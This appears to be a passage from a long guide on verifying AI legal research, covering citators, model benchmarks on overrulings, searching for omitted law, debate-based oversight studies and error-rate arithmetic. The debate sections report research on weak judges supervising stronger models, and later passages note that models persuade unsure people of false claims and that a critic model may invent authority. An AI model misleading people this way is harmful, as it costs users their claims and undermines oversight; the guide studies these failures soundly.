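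His figures describe the products as of 2018, and most newer comparisons come from companies that sell citators. LexisNexis, which owns Shepard's, compared the signals on 1,000 evidence cases in June 2026. Shepard's put a signal on 98.7% of them, while KeyCite left 77.3% without a flag. Most of the extra signals were blue or green. LexisNexis presents them as an advantage but did not test whether any signal was correct. Shepard's marked 2.6% of the cases red and KeyCite 2.4%, though not necessarily the same cases.

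Filevine has the opposite interest, because it wants lawyers to leave both services. Rizner looked up the negative treatments of one New York foreclosure decision, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, in reported opinions. He found 28 on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with about 41% overlap, and concluded that a lawyer with only one service might miss opinions listed on the other. If he divided the shared opinions by the combined total, the two services shared 12 of 29 opinions, and Westlaw listed all but one of the opinions on Lexis. His test doesn't show whether Westlaw found more real negative treatment or labeled more harmless citations as negative.

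Filevine reports that in another test its citator caught all 14 "silent" overrulings, while KeyCite and Shepard's caught none. In a silent overruling, a later opinion undermines a decision without citing it, so citation-based tools are poorly suited to detect the conflict. The result supports using a second method to find such conflicts, but it does not show which product is better on ordinary cases.

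The safest way to check an important authority is to use two citators and read every decision that either one labels as overruling or reversing it. Someone with one citator or none can search a free database for the case's name and words such as "overruled" or "abrogated", starting with the newest decisions. This search can also miss cases, because no free database is complete.

### Whether language models can recognize an overruling

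AI developers hope to replace much of the editors' work. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes an attempt by the Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener. The team tested models on about 1,000 Supreme Court decisions, 149 of which the Court had overruled. It gave each model the six sentences before and after every mention of the decision in a later case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90%, and Mistral Large was the only one with precision above 80%.

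At least a fifth of Claude's flags were therefore false alarms, though most were correct. Gao calls the mix of cases realistic, but about 15% of the cases were overruled, while only about 2.5% of those in LexisNexis's comparison had a red signal. A larger share of the flags would be false alarms on ordinary cases.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models whole opinions instead of excerpts. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which a majority had expressly overruled an earlier decision. The overruling opinions had a median length of about 17,600 words, including any dissents. The researchers asked three questions about each pair:

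- Which case or cases did this opinion overrule?
- Did this case overrule that earlier one? The correct answer was always "true".
- Did the earlier case overrule the later one? This is impossible, so the correct answer was always "false".

The models could also answer "unknown" to the second and third questions.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the real overruling | Rejected the impossible one |
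|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Some wrong answers to the first question were partly right. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions, and one model's answer included only one of them. Other answers gave a case that the opinion discussed but did not overrule. One model's answer was that *Garland v. Washington* (1914) had overruled a 1925 case.

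GPT-5 was much worse on old opinions. It answered the first question correctly for 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, from 75% to 65%. The oldest group had only 17 pairs, so GPT-5's 35% is six correct answers. The researchers suggest that the models had seen less of the older legal language in training.

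The perfect scores on the third question are weak evidence of skill, since a model that answered "false" every time would also score 100%. The second question is more useful for choosing a model. GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" 55 times and answered "unknown" only three times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered "false" only five times and answered "unknown" 131 times. When Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "true" or "false", it was right 95% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5. Someone who can read the opinions herself may prefer the model that answers "unknown" more often.

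These models were from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. But the task was easier than a real check, because each overruling was explicit and the models already had the opinion that contained it. Someone checking *Dr. Miles* would first have to find *Leegin*.

### Classifying milder treatment

Demir and Canbaz tested four models on the finer judgments that citator editors make. They used Hellyer's own annotations, leaving out relationships he considered ambiguous and those whose citing opinions they could not get from CourtListener. For each of the remaining 239 relationships, the models had to choose one of five broad classes and, separately, a more specific label such as "criticized by" or "not followed by". If Hellyer had accepted several labels, any of them counted as correct.

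Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad classes, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the specific labels, with 67.7%. But the sample was lopsided, so a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65% on the broad classes. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed nine of the 30 invalidated cases (70% recall), where an error would matter most.

The paper describes the models' input as selected paragraphs about the cited case in one passage and as the full opinion in another. If the models got only the selected paragraphs, the scores don't measure how well the models can find them.

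Some disagreements had no clear right answer. For example, an Illinois bankruptcy court wrote that the rule in *In re Matthews* led to inequitable results and refused to follow it. The model chose "criticized or questioned", while Hellyer's label was "not followed", but either description would alert a lawyer. The model made a clearer mistake with *Kail v. Heckler*, reporting that a court had narrowed the precedent when it had only corrected a party's exaggerated reading of it.

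Verma found that several models in his citation tests rejected valid citations when the surrounding passage distinguished or criticized the cited case. This suggests that models may mistake a court's disagreement with a case for an error in the citation. The finding is tentative because each of these test sets had fewer than 40 examples.

### Counting serious errors more heavily

Plain accuracy treats a confusion between "criticized" and "questioned" as no better than a failure to notice an overruling. Demir and Canbaz therefore ranked the five broad classes by severity:

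| Class | What the later court did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral citation | Cited the case without weakening it | 1 |
| Conflict noted | Pointed out that authorities disagree | 2 |
| Limited or distinguished | Declined to apply or extend the case | 3 |
| Criticized or questioned | Disagreed with the case or doubted it | 4 |
| Invalidated | Reversed or overruled the case, or recognized that it was no longer law | 5 |

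Their *average severity error* is the average distance between the correct score and the model's score. They describe it in words, and as a formula it amounts to this, where *t* is the correct score, *p* is the model's score and *n* is the number of relationships:

Average severity error = (|t₁ − p₁| + |t₂ − p₂| + … + |tₙ − pₙ|) ÷ n

Labeling an overruled case "neutral" adds 4 points to a model's total, while labeling a criticized case "limited" adds 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average on the broad classes, 0.39 points per relationship. Over 239 relationships, that implies a total of 94 points. The model made 50 errors, so they averaged almost two steps on the scale.

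Scoring errors by severity can change which model looks best. GPT-5-mini chose more of the specific labels correctly than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its mistakes were more serious on average, so its average severity error on that task was higher (0.43 compared with 0.38).

The formula counts errors in both directions equally. Calling an overruled case neutral adds 4 points, and so does calling a neutral case overruled. This is a weakness for anyone checking legal claims, because the first mistake can lose a lawsuit, while a person can correct the second by reading the later opinion. Recall on invalidated cases is therefore a better first measure for choosing a tool, and the severity score is useful for comparing tools that do well on it.

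## Finding what the answer left out

A cyclist breaks her arm in a New York City pothole and asks an AI system how long she has to sue the city. The system answers that she has three years, because section 214(5) of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR) sets that deadline for personal injury suits. The section exists, and the answer describes it correctly. But section 50-i of the state's General Municipal Law gives people injured by a city's negligence only one year and 90 days to sue, and section 50-e requires them to send the city written notice of the claim within 90 days. If she relied on the answer and waited two years, she would lose her claim.

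Omissions are the hardest errors to spot because the answer contains nothing to compare with a source. A checker can catch a fabricated case by searching for it and a misdescribed case by reading it. But when a statute is missing, as § 1658 was from the dismissed worker's answer, every citation can still be accurate. The checker has to search for law without knowing whether it exists or how it is worded.

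### Five ways to search for missing authority

Each of these searches can miss things that another one finds, so an important answer needs all five.

| Search | What it could find for the cyclist |
|---|---|
| Annotated code | A cross-reference from the three-year deadline to shorter ones |
| Treatise or practice guide | A chapter on suing cities, with the notice rule and the deadline together |
| Recent decisions citing the statute | A suit against a city in which the court refused to apply the three years |
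| Search for the opposite conclusion | Suits over potholes that courts dismissed as too late |
| Search by someone who has not seen the answer | Rules that have nothing to do with deadlines |

An annotated code prints each section of a statute with cross-references and short summaries of decisions that interpret it. The two main ones for federal law are *United States Code Annotated*, on Westlaw, and *United States Code Service*, on Lexis. Treatises are organized by legal problem instead of section number, so they often discuss provisions from different parts of the code together. Editors choose what to include in both annotated codes and treatises, and new law takes time to appear in either.

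The checker finds decisions citing the statute by searching for the section number, in each form courts use, together with a word from the facts, such as "municipality". She starts with the newest decisions from the highest court. In a recent case on similar facts, lawyers for both sides have usually cited the statutes they needed, and the court often gathers them in a paragraph or two of its opinion.

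She searches for cases that reached the opposite conclusion from the AI's answer. Searching for "three years personal injury New York" will return many suits against private defendants, all of which seem to confirm the answer. Searching for "action against city dismissed untimely" is much more likely to lead to section 50-i.

A colleague who has the facts, the place and the date, but hasn't seen the AI's answer, should do the last search. People who have read the answer tend to search with its vocabulary, which here is about deadlines. Someone who starts from the word "pothole" may find section 7-201 of the city's Administrative Code, which bars most of these suits unless the city already had written notice of the defect. New York's courts recognize exceptions to such laws, for instance when the city's own negligent work created the hazard, so the checker has to search again with the terms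 found in each new authority.

### How little search results overlap

In *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, Mart (2017) tested whether databases that hold the same decisions return roughly the same cases. She ran 50 keyword searches in six databases of American case law and compared the top ten results. She limited each search to the reported decisions of one jurisdiction, so the six collections searched were nearly identical.

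About 40% of the cases appeared in only one database. Another 25% appeared in two, and about 7% in five or six. When Mart compared Lexis and Westlaw alone, their top ten results overlapped by 28%, according to the ABA Journal. One search returned 25 cases in one database and 1,730 in another.

Some of the cases that only one database returned were irrelevant, so missing them did no harm. Mart's research assistants judged 67% of Westlaw's results and 57% of Lexis's relevant, compared with 40% to 45% for the other four databases. But she reports that 33% of Westlaw's results and 20% of Lexis's were both relevant and unique to that service. These figures are approximate, because the assistants agreed only moderately about what was relevant.

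The same database can also give different results at different times. Mart ran one search, "right to receive information", in 2013 and again in 2016. Only three of Lexis's original top ten cases were still in its top ten. All seven replacements were already in the database in 2013, so new decisions don't explain the change.

Mart's study is good evidence against treating the first page of results as complete. This matters for AI research tools because they typically search one company's collection and give the model only the top-ranked passages. Her figures do not mean, however, that a lawyer with one database misses 40% of the law. A case outside the top ten may be twelfth on the list, and she designed the searches as starting points for a researcher to refine. The companies have also changed their search software since the study.

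### Estimating how much is still missing

Comparing the results of two searches can give a rough estimate of how many authorities both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose the checker finds 20 relevant authorities and her colleague, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on her list. The colleague found half of the authorities she had found. If he also found half of all the relevant authorities, his 15 are half of the total, so there are 30. In general:

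Estimated total = (first search × second search) ÷ authorities in common = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different authorities, so about five are still missing. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap.

| Authorities in common | Estimated total | Found so far | Probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 8 | about 38 | 27 | about 11 |
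| 5 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The formula assumes that the second search is equally likely to find an authority whether or not the first search found it. Legal searches usually violate this assumption, because some authorities are easier to find than others. If 50 authorities are relevant but only 25 use the usual legal phrase, two people who both search for that phrase might each find 20 of those 25, with 16 in common. The formula would then give a total of 25. Together they would have found 24, so they would think they had missed one when they had actually missed 26.

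Similar searches therefore make the estimate too optimistic. Two people who use different databases and different starting search terms will get a more accurate figure, as long as both look for the same kind of authority. If one searched only statutes and the other only cases, their results would not overlap and the formula would be useless. Both also need to remove irrelevant authorities from their full results before counting. For two top-ten lists that overlap by 28%, the formula gives a total of about 36, but that number mostly reflects the decision to stop at ten.

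The estimate doesn't show which authorities are missing either. Finding five more decisions that apply a settled rule wouldn't change the cyclist's answer, but finding section 50-i alone would.

### When to stop

The checker can stop after all five searches if the last two used different words or a different database and turned up nothing new that matters. She continues if she has found an authority that supports the opposite conclusion and can't explain why it doesn't apply. Law librarians often tell students to stop when new searches keep returning authorities they have already seen, but that can happen too early if the searches are all similar.

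How far she should search also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A missed deadline usually can't be undone, so a claim about a deadline justifies searching a second database and asking a colleague to help. Whatever the stakes, she should write down the databases, the search terms, the dates and what each search found, because "no contrary authority found" means very little without that record.

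### Whether models notice that authority is missing

This work would be easier if a model could detect when it lacked the authority it needed. In the October 2026 test described earlier, Demir replaced the correct holding in some questions with one from another case. Text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

In one question, a court had cited *In re Bernal*, a Ninth Circuit decision, while discussing whether to create a remedy. The substituted holding was about claims and remedies pursued too late. All six text-generating models chose it. Three of the four decision models, which return a probability for each option, correctly rejected every holding on the list.

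The text-generating models made the opposite mistake much less often, rejecting the correct holding in fewer than 8% of the questions that included it. Demir thinks the imbalance comes from training and testing that reward answering and give no credit for declining. Overall accuracy can hide the problem. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was right on 75% of all questions after training on the correct answers, and on 64% after training on the probabilities of a cautious decision model called Jev. But the version trained on Jev's probabilities picked a wrong holding less often when none was correct (31% compared with 38%).

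Which version is better depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary human review. Demir knows of no measurement of this for legal research, so he tried several values. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sends more than half the questions to a person and cuts wrong citations to about 2% or less.

The test was easier than noticing a missing statute because it gave the models a short list of options, including "none of these". The cyclist's AI system had no list of deadlines with an option for "a shorter one applies".

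### The duty to disclose adverse authority

Courts rely partly on opposing lawyers to bring out missing law, since each side has a reason to find what the other left out. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, also forbids a lawyer to knowingly leave out authority from the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to the client and that the other side has not disclosed. A lawyer who told a New York court that the cyclist had three years to sue, but knew about section 50-i, would have to disclose that section if the city's lawyers had overlooked it.

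The duty covers only authority that the lawyer knows about, and it does not extend to a persuasive decision from another state. It does not by itself require a search, although other rules require lawyers to be competent and to make reasonable inquiries before filing. New proposals about AI mostly concern what a filing contains. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would have signers represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The cyclist's answer would satisfy both requirements as he describes them.

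Opposing lawyers can miss the same statute. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may not execute someone for raping a child if the child was not killed. The majority relied partly on how few jurisdictions allowed such executions, and it counted federal law among those that did not. Congress had authorized the death penalty for child rape under military law in 2006, but neither side had told the Court. A military-law blogger pointed this out after the decision, and the Court amended its opinion but kept the result.

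Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has no opposing lawyer until a dispute begins, which may be after the deadline, so the checker has to look for the opposing arguments herself.

### A second model told to refute the answer

The easiest way to find what an answer left out is to give a second model the facts, the place, the date and the first model's conclusion. Tell it to assume the conclusion is wrong and to name the statute or decision that defeats it, with the section or page and the exact words. This demands more than asking "Is this answer correct?", since a model can respond to that by just agreeing.

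A useful objection points the checker to law that the answer left out. She might never have thought of the General Municipal Law, but once an objection cites section 50-i as setting a shorter deadline, she can read the section in a few minutes and see that it applies. However, a model that is required to object will often produce an objection to a sound answer too, and may invent the authority for it, so she treats every objection as a lead and checks its citation like any other.

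In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured the value of such a critic on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known correct answers. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In some runs, a critic then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have accepted. The score did not change significantly in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those pairs, the judge checked the work far less often when it had a critique,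 and summarized the critique instead of testing it.

A person could easily do the same with a legal objection. The result suggests using a critic that is better than the person at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also suggests reading the authority the critic cites, even when the objection sounds convincing. The critic does not have to be stronger than the model that gave the first answer. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and they did not test whether the result holds in fields like law, where no program can verify the answer.

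### Debate before a less expert judge

In a full debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can only question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in the position of the judge in consultancy.

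*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. They argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, and could quote the story. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text. In consultancy, a single model argued alone, for the wrong answer half the time.

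| What the judge had | Language-model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two models debating | 76% | 88% |

A language-model judge that could read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the models improved more at defending the right answer than the wrong one. When judges heard from only a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made them less accurate. Human judges also had a good sense of when to trust a debate. They were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their decisions, and 94% of those decisions were right.

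Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic, with 128 questions each. All the judges were language models. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

A judge answering alone was a harder baseline for debate to beat. When only the debaters had the article containing the answer, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though no debate worked as well as letting the judge read the article. Debate helped a little or not at all when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

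In the tests most relevant to someone using a chatbot, the adviser chose its own answer. It chose correctly 71% to 84% of the time on tasks without a hidden article. Judges found its right and wrong choices about equally convincing. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected the wrong choices much more often, but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

These models are now old, but the newer experiment by Elasky and colleagues also found that longer exchanges add little. In that experiment, one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit of a debate with rebuttals. Of the two older studies, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues found that human judges did no better when they could ask the debaters questions.

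### Debate on legal questions

In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had groups of three models discuss 264 questions based on the Japanese bar exam. The models received one or more articles of the Civil Code and had to decide whether a statement followed from them. For example, one article lets an adult under guardianship cancel transactions, except purchases of daily necessities, so the statement that the guardian may cancel such a purchase is false. The models either discussed each question until enough of them agreed or voted after a fixed number of rounds.

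| Model | One model alone | Discussion until agreement | Discussion, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Discussion helped two of the models, did not help the strongest and made the weakest worse. In tests with Qwen3-8B, adding more models raised accuracy slightly, but adding more rounds of discussion lowered it because the models began to confirm one another's mistakes.

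*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) tested a format closer to a trial. One copy of GPT-5-mini argued as plaintiff that the answer to a question was yes, another argued as defendant that it was no, the plaintiff replied, and a third copy decided. On 1,000 legal questions and 250 logic questions, the courtroom format and two other group formats scored about the same overall as a single model.

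The formats changed individual answers on roughly 7.5% to 10% of the questions. When the courtroom format disagreed with the single model, it was right 47% of the time, and the single model was right the other 53%, since every question had a yes-or-no answer. A checker would gain nothing by replacing the single model's answer with the courtroom format's. She could still use the disagreements to find questions that need a person, because both methods were about as accurate as a coin toss on them.

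Nguyen and colleagues supplied the articles needed for each answer, and most of the legal questions in the other study also came with the relevant text. Neither experiment shows whether debaters would bring up a statute that nobody had supplied.

### Where debate can fail

**Shared errors.** In the debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, one debater always defended the correct answer. In a real dispute about the cyclist's deadline, one model might argue for three years and the other for two, leaving the judge with two wrong answers. This is more likely when both models learned from similar text. In the Chinese experiment on old and new law, all nine models tended to apply the newer code to old events, so an opponent from the same group could easily share the mistake. Agreement between two copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing. Using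 models from different companies helps somewhat, and separate searches in different databases probably help more.

A fluent argument can persuade people even when it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their own view, models persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. False claims did relatively worse with people who were already confident in the truth. Most people who ask a chatbot about the law are unsure of the answer, so they are in the more vulnerable group. Lawyers may be vulnerable too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experienced members of a Polish appeals body reviewed models' answers to its qualifying exam and worried that the answers' "deceptive fluency" would mislead inexperienced practitioners. A checker can reduce the risk by reading the statute and writing down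 her own view before reading either model's argument.

**Judges who cannot read the sources.** Khan and colleagues regard verified quotations as essential to their results, because without them a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to know. Software can match quotations from statutes and decisions in the same way, but a match proves less in law, because the law can change after a decision is published, while a science-fiction story stays the same. A debater defending the ban on minimum resale prices could quote *Dr. Miles* accurately, and the program would mark the words as verified even though the Supreme Court overruled the case in *Leegin*. A judge without access to later law would depend on the other debater to point this out.

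## Measuring how reliable the checking is

Every checker misses some errors and flags some sound citations, whether it is a lawyer, a search program or a second AI model. A test can measure a checker's recall, the share of errors it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of sound citations it flags. Someone reading a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on both rates and on how common errors are in the document.

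### From test scores to a real document

Suppose a law firm has 1,000 citations to court decisions, 50 of which give the wrong page, and runs GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning on all of them. In Verma's tests on court opinions, this model caught 59.8% of the wrong pages and flagged 13.1% of the sound citations. At those rates, the firm would get these results:

- Wrong pages caught: 50 × 0.598 ≈ 30, so 20 get through.
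- Sound citations flagged: 950 × 0.131 ≈ 124.
- Share of flags that are right (precision): 30 ÷ (30 + 124) ≈ 19%.

Only about one in five of the citations the model flags is bad, because sound citations outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1. The 846 citations it passes include the 20 bad ones it missed, so 2.4% of them are wrong, compared with 5% before the check.

The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and flagged 4.1% of the sound citations.

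| Bad citations per 1,000 | GPT-5.4: caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Claude Opus 4.6: caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 130 | 4% | 4 | 41 | 8% |
| 50 | 30 | 124 | 19% | 18 | 39 | 32% |
| 200 | 120 | 105 | 53% | 73 | 33 | 69% |
| 500 | 299 | 66 | 82% | 183 | 21 | 90% |

Which model is better depends on how serious a missed error would be. With 50 bad citations, GPT-5.4 catches about 12 more errors than Claude Opus 4.6 and raises about 85 more false alarms, or roughly seven for each additional error caught. Those false alarms are worth accepting for a brief that is about to go to court, where a missed error may lead to a sanction. Claude Opus 4.6 is better if the reviewer has time for only about 60 flags, or if a flag takes effect before anyone reviews it, for instance when software deletes the flagged citation. It is also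 better for checking many documents with few errors, because with 10 bad citations per 1,000, GPT-5.4 raises about 38 more false alarms for each additional error it catches.

These figures cover only wrong pages in court opinions. Both models caught over 99% of citations to an unrelated case. On briefs, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the wrong pages, which would be 41 of the firm's 50. But it also flagged 14.4% of the sound citations, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. When nearly all the citations are sound, catching more of the wrong ones does little to raise that share.

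### How errors accumulate

If a checker judges each claim correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it judges every claim in a twelve-claim answer correctly only 0.97¹² ≈ 69% of the time. At 90% per claim the figure is 28%, and at 99% it is 89%. To get all twelve right 95% of the time, the checker would need to be right on 99.6% of individual claims.

The checker's mistakes are often not independent, because misreading one statute can make it misjudge several claims. In a hundred answers with twelve claims each, a checker with 97% accuracy misjudges 36 of the 1,200 claims. The number of answers checked without a mistake then ranges from 64, if each mistake falls in a different answer, to 97, if all the mistakes fall in three answers. The 69% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore near the low end of the range.

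False alarms also accumulate across a document. If a document has twelve sound citations, the chance of at least one being flagged is 81% at GPT-5.4's false positive rate and 40% at Claude Opus 4.6's. A firm that used GPT-5.4 and rejected every flagged document would reject most of its good documents with twelve citations.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test from the benchmarking company Vals AI, shows how missed requirements add up over a whole answer. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the weighted credit but met every requirement on only 42.9% of the questions. Five or six independent requirements, each met 85% of the time, would produce a similar gap. Models missed at least one of the most heavily weighted requirements on 29.5% of the questions, so the omissions were not trivial.

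### What a clean sample proves

A firm that can't check every citation may check a random sample. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the firm can rule out only error rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a 3% error rate, about one such sample in twenty would contain no errors, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

For other sample sizes, if no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of citations checked. With 30 citations the error rate could still be as high as about 10%, and with 300 it could be about 1%. A firm that wants to be confident its error rate is below 1% therefore has to check about 300 citations and find no errors.

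The rule works only if the sample is random and the checker finds every error in it. The first 100 citations in a set of briefs may be mostly famous cases, which models rarely get wrong. If the checker catches only 60% of errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 5% even when the checker finds no errors in a sample of 100.

To learn what an automated checker misses, the firm has to sample the citations that the checker passed, since checking the flagged ones shows only its false alarms. Even then, a random sample of 100 of the 846 citations that GPT-5.4 passed would have about a one in twelve chance of including none of the 20 errors it missed.

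### Building a test that one statute cannot pass

In most tests of citation checking, the checker gets a claim and its source and decides whether they match. A checker could score perfectly on such a test and still approve the Pennsylvania worker's two-year answer. A better test includes answers like hers and records what a checker must find to refute them.

| Part of the test item | Example |
|---|---|
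| Facts | An employer in Pennsylvania dismissed a worker because of her race three years ago |
| Date | October 2026 |
| Misleading answer | She is too late, because § 1981 borrows a two-year deadline (*Goodman*) |
| Correct answer | She has four years, so she can still sue |
| Sources needed | 28 U.S.C. § 1658(a), the 1991 amendment to § 1981, and *Jones* |
| Variant in which the answer is right | The employer refused to hire her |

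*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a position paper by Taranukhin and Shwartz, recommends pairing every question with a near miss, a similar question in which a changed fact changes the correct answer. In the paper's example, someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. The court rules set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but the next paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. If her opponent had been a private company, the 30-day answer would have been right. Testing both versions prevents a checker from scoring well by objecting to everything.

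The researcher then scores the checker's verdict and its sources separately. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) did this for four models' answers to 238 questions from Taiwan's bar exam, each with a known governing provision. In criminal law, depending on the model, 24% to 42% of valid responses gave the right answer without citing that provision, and a test that scored only the answers would have given them full marks. Another 15% to 22% cited the provision but gave the wrong answer.

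The same split helps diagnose a checker. If it rejects the two-year answer without finding § 1658, it may have guessed, and a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. If it finds § 1658 and still accepts the answer, a better search won't help, because the problem is in how it reads the statute.

The source score is the share of needed sources that the checker found. Because two of the three sources may not be enough to refute the answer, the researcher should also report how often the checker found all of them. Some sources can replace others. For example, *Jones* explains both § 1658 and the 1991 Act, so the researcher has to decide in advance whether citing *Jones* alone earns full credit.

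Writing convincing wrong answers takes skill, and a language model can help. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reproduces instructions for having a model turn a legal text into a misleading one. The suggested methods are shifting effective dates, changing whom a provision covers, altering how authorities relate to each other and adding loosely related details, all without stating the wrong conclusion. These methods change the text itself, but a test of missing law needs accurate quotations, so the writer would instead choose a real provision that is out of date or has a different scope.

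### When experts disagree with each other or the key

Experts don't always agree on the correct answers for a test. In Verma's study, the three legal analysts all judged the same ten citations from court opinions and ten from briefs. They were unanimous on nine of the citations from opinions and eight of those from briefs. On the larger samples from briefs, one analyst agreed with the expected answers 92% of the time and another only 70%. A model that scores 85% on such a test may therefore be doing as well as a careful person would.

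Researchers often report agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the briefs, kappa was −0.07, meaning that the analysts agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. Verma attributes this to the mix of labels. His figures fit a set in which the analysts chose one label 28 times out of 30. Pairs of analysts would then agree 86.7% of the time, while people choosing labels at random in the same proportions would agree 87.6% of the time. So kappa is (0.867 − 0.876) ÷ (1 − 0.876) ≈ −0.07. Verma prefers a measure that estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.85. A better remedy is a larger sample with a more even mix of sound and bad citations, because ten cases with nearly identical labels show little about how well experts agree.

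Some researchers leave out disputed items, as Demir and Canbaz did when they tested models on how later courts treat a precedent. Of the 239 relationships that remained, 46 still had more than one acceptable label. Excluding disputed items makes scores easier to interpret, but it also makes the test easier than real work. Taranukhin and Shwartz would keep disputed items under the label "unsettled" and report agreement separately for each kind of judgment.

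The key can also be wrong. In the test on unemployment insurance, most of STARA's apparent false positives were provisions that government lawyers had missed. Afane and colleagues rechecked three of the questions for all the systems. STARA was right in 7 of the 9 cases where it had reported a provision missing from the key, Lexis+ AI in 3 of 8, and Westlaw AI in 5 of 47. An expert should therefore review each system's disagreements with the key before counting them as errors. The expert should also review some of the items on which the system and the key agree, because both may have missed the same provision.

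### Planted errors and natural ones

The score also depends on how the researchers made the errors. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), Demir and Canbaz had a language model write 849 accurate short descriptions of 85 decisions by New York's highest court and then distort them. Some distortions contradicted the decision, for instance by reversing its outcome. Others added something the decision didn't contain, such as a precedent it never cited. Seven models then received each full decision and labeled 3,396 claims as supported, refuted or not found.

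The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. It accepted 3.5% of the bad claims as supported and rejected fewer than 1% of the good ones. In the law firm's 1,000 citations, a checker this accurate would catch 48 of the 50 errors and raise at most about five false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be right. With Verma's figures for GPT-5.4, one in five would be right.

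Both results can be correct, because misstating a decision is a different error from citing the wrong page. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage, since it extracted the real examples that guided the writing of the test claims and probably wrote those claims too. A software vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the vendor also describes the errors in the test.

All seven models were better at spotting contradictions than missing support. Together they accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't address. Background knowledge caused some of the hardest cases. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident." The decision identified the traffic law only by number, but the law does cover that offense, and models often marked the claim as supported. A lawyer might accept that description,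 but a model that fills gaps from memory will also do so when its memory is wrong or out of date.

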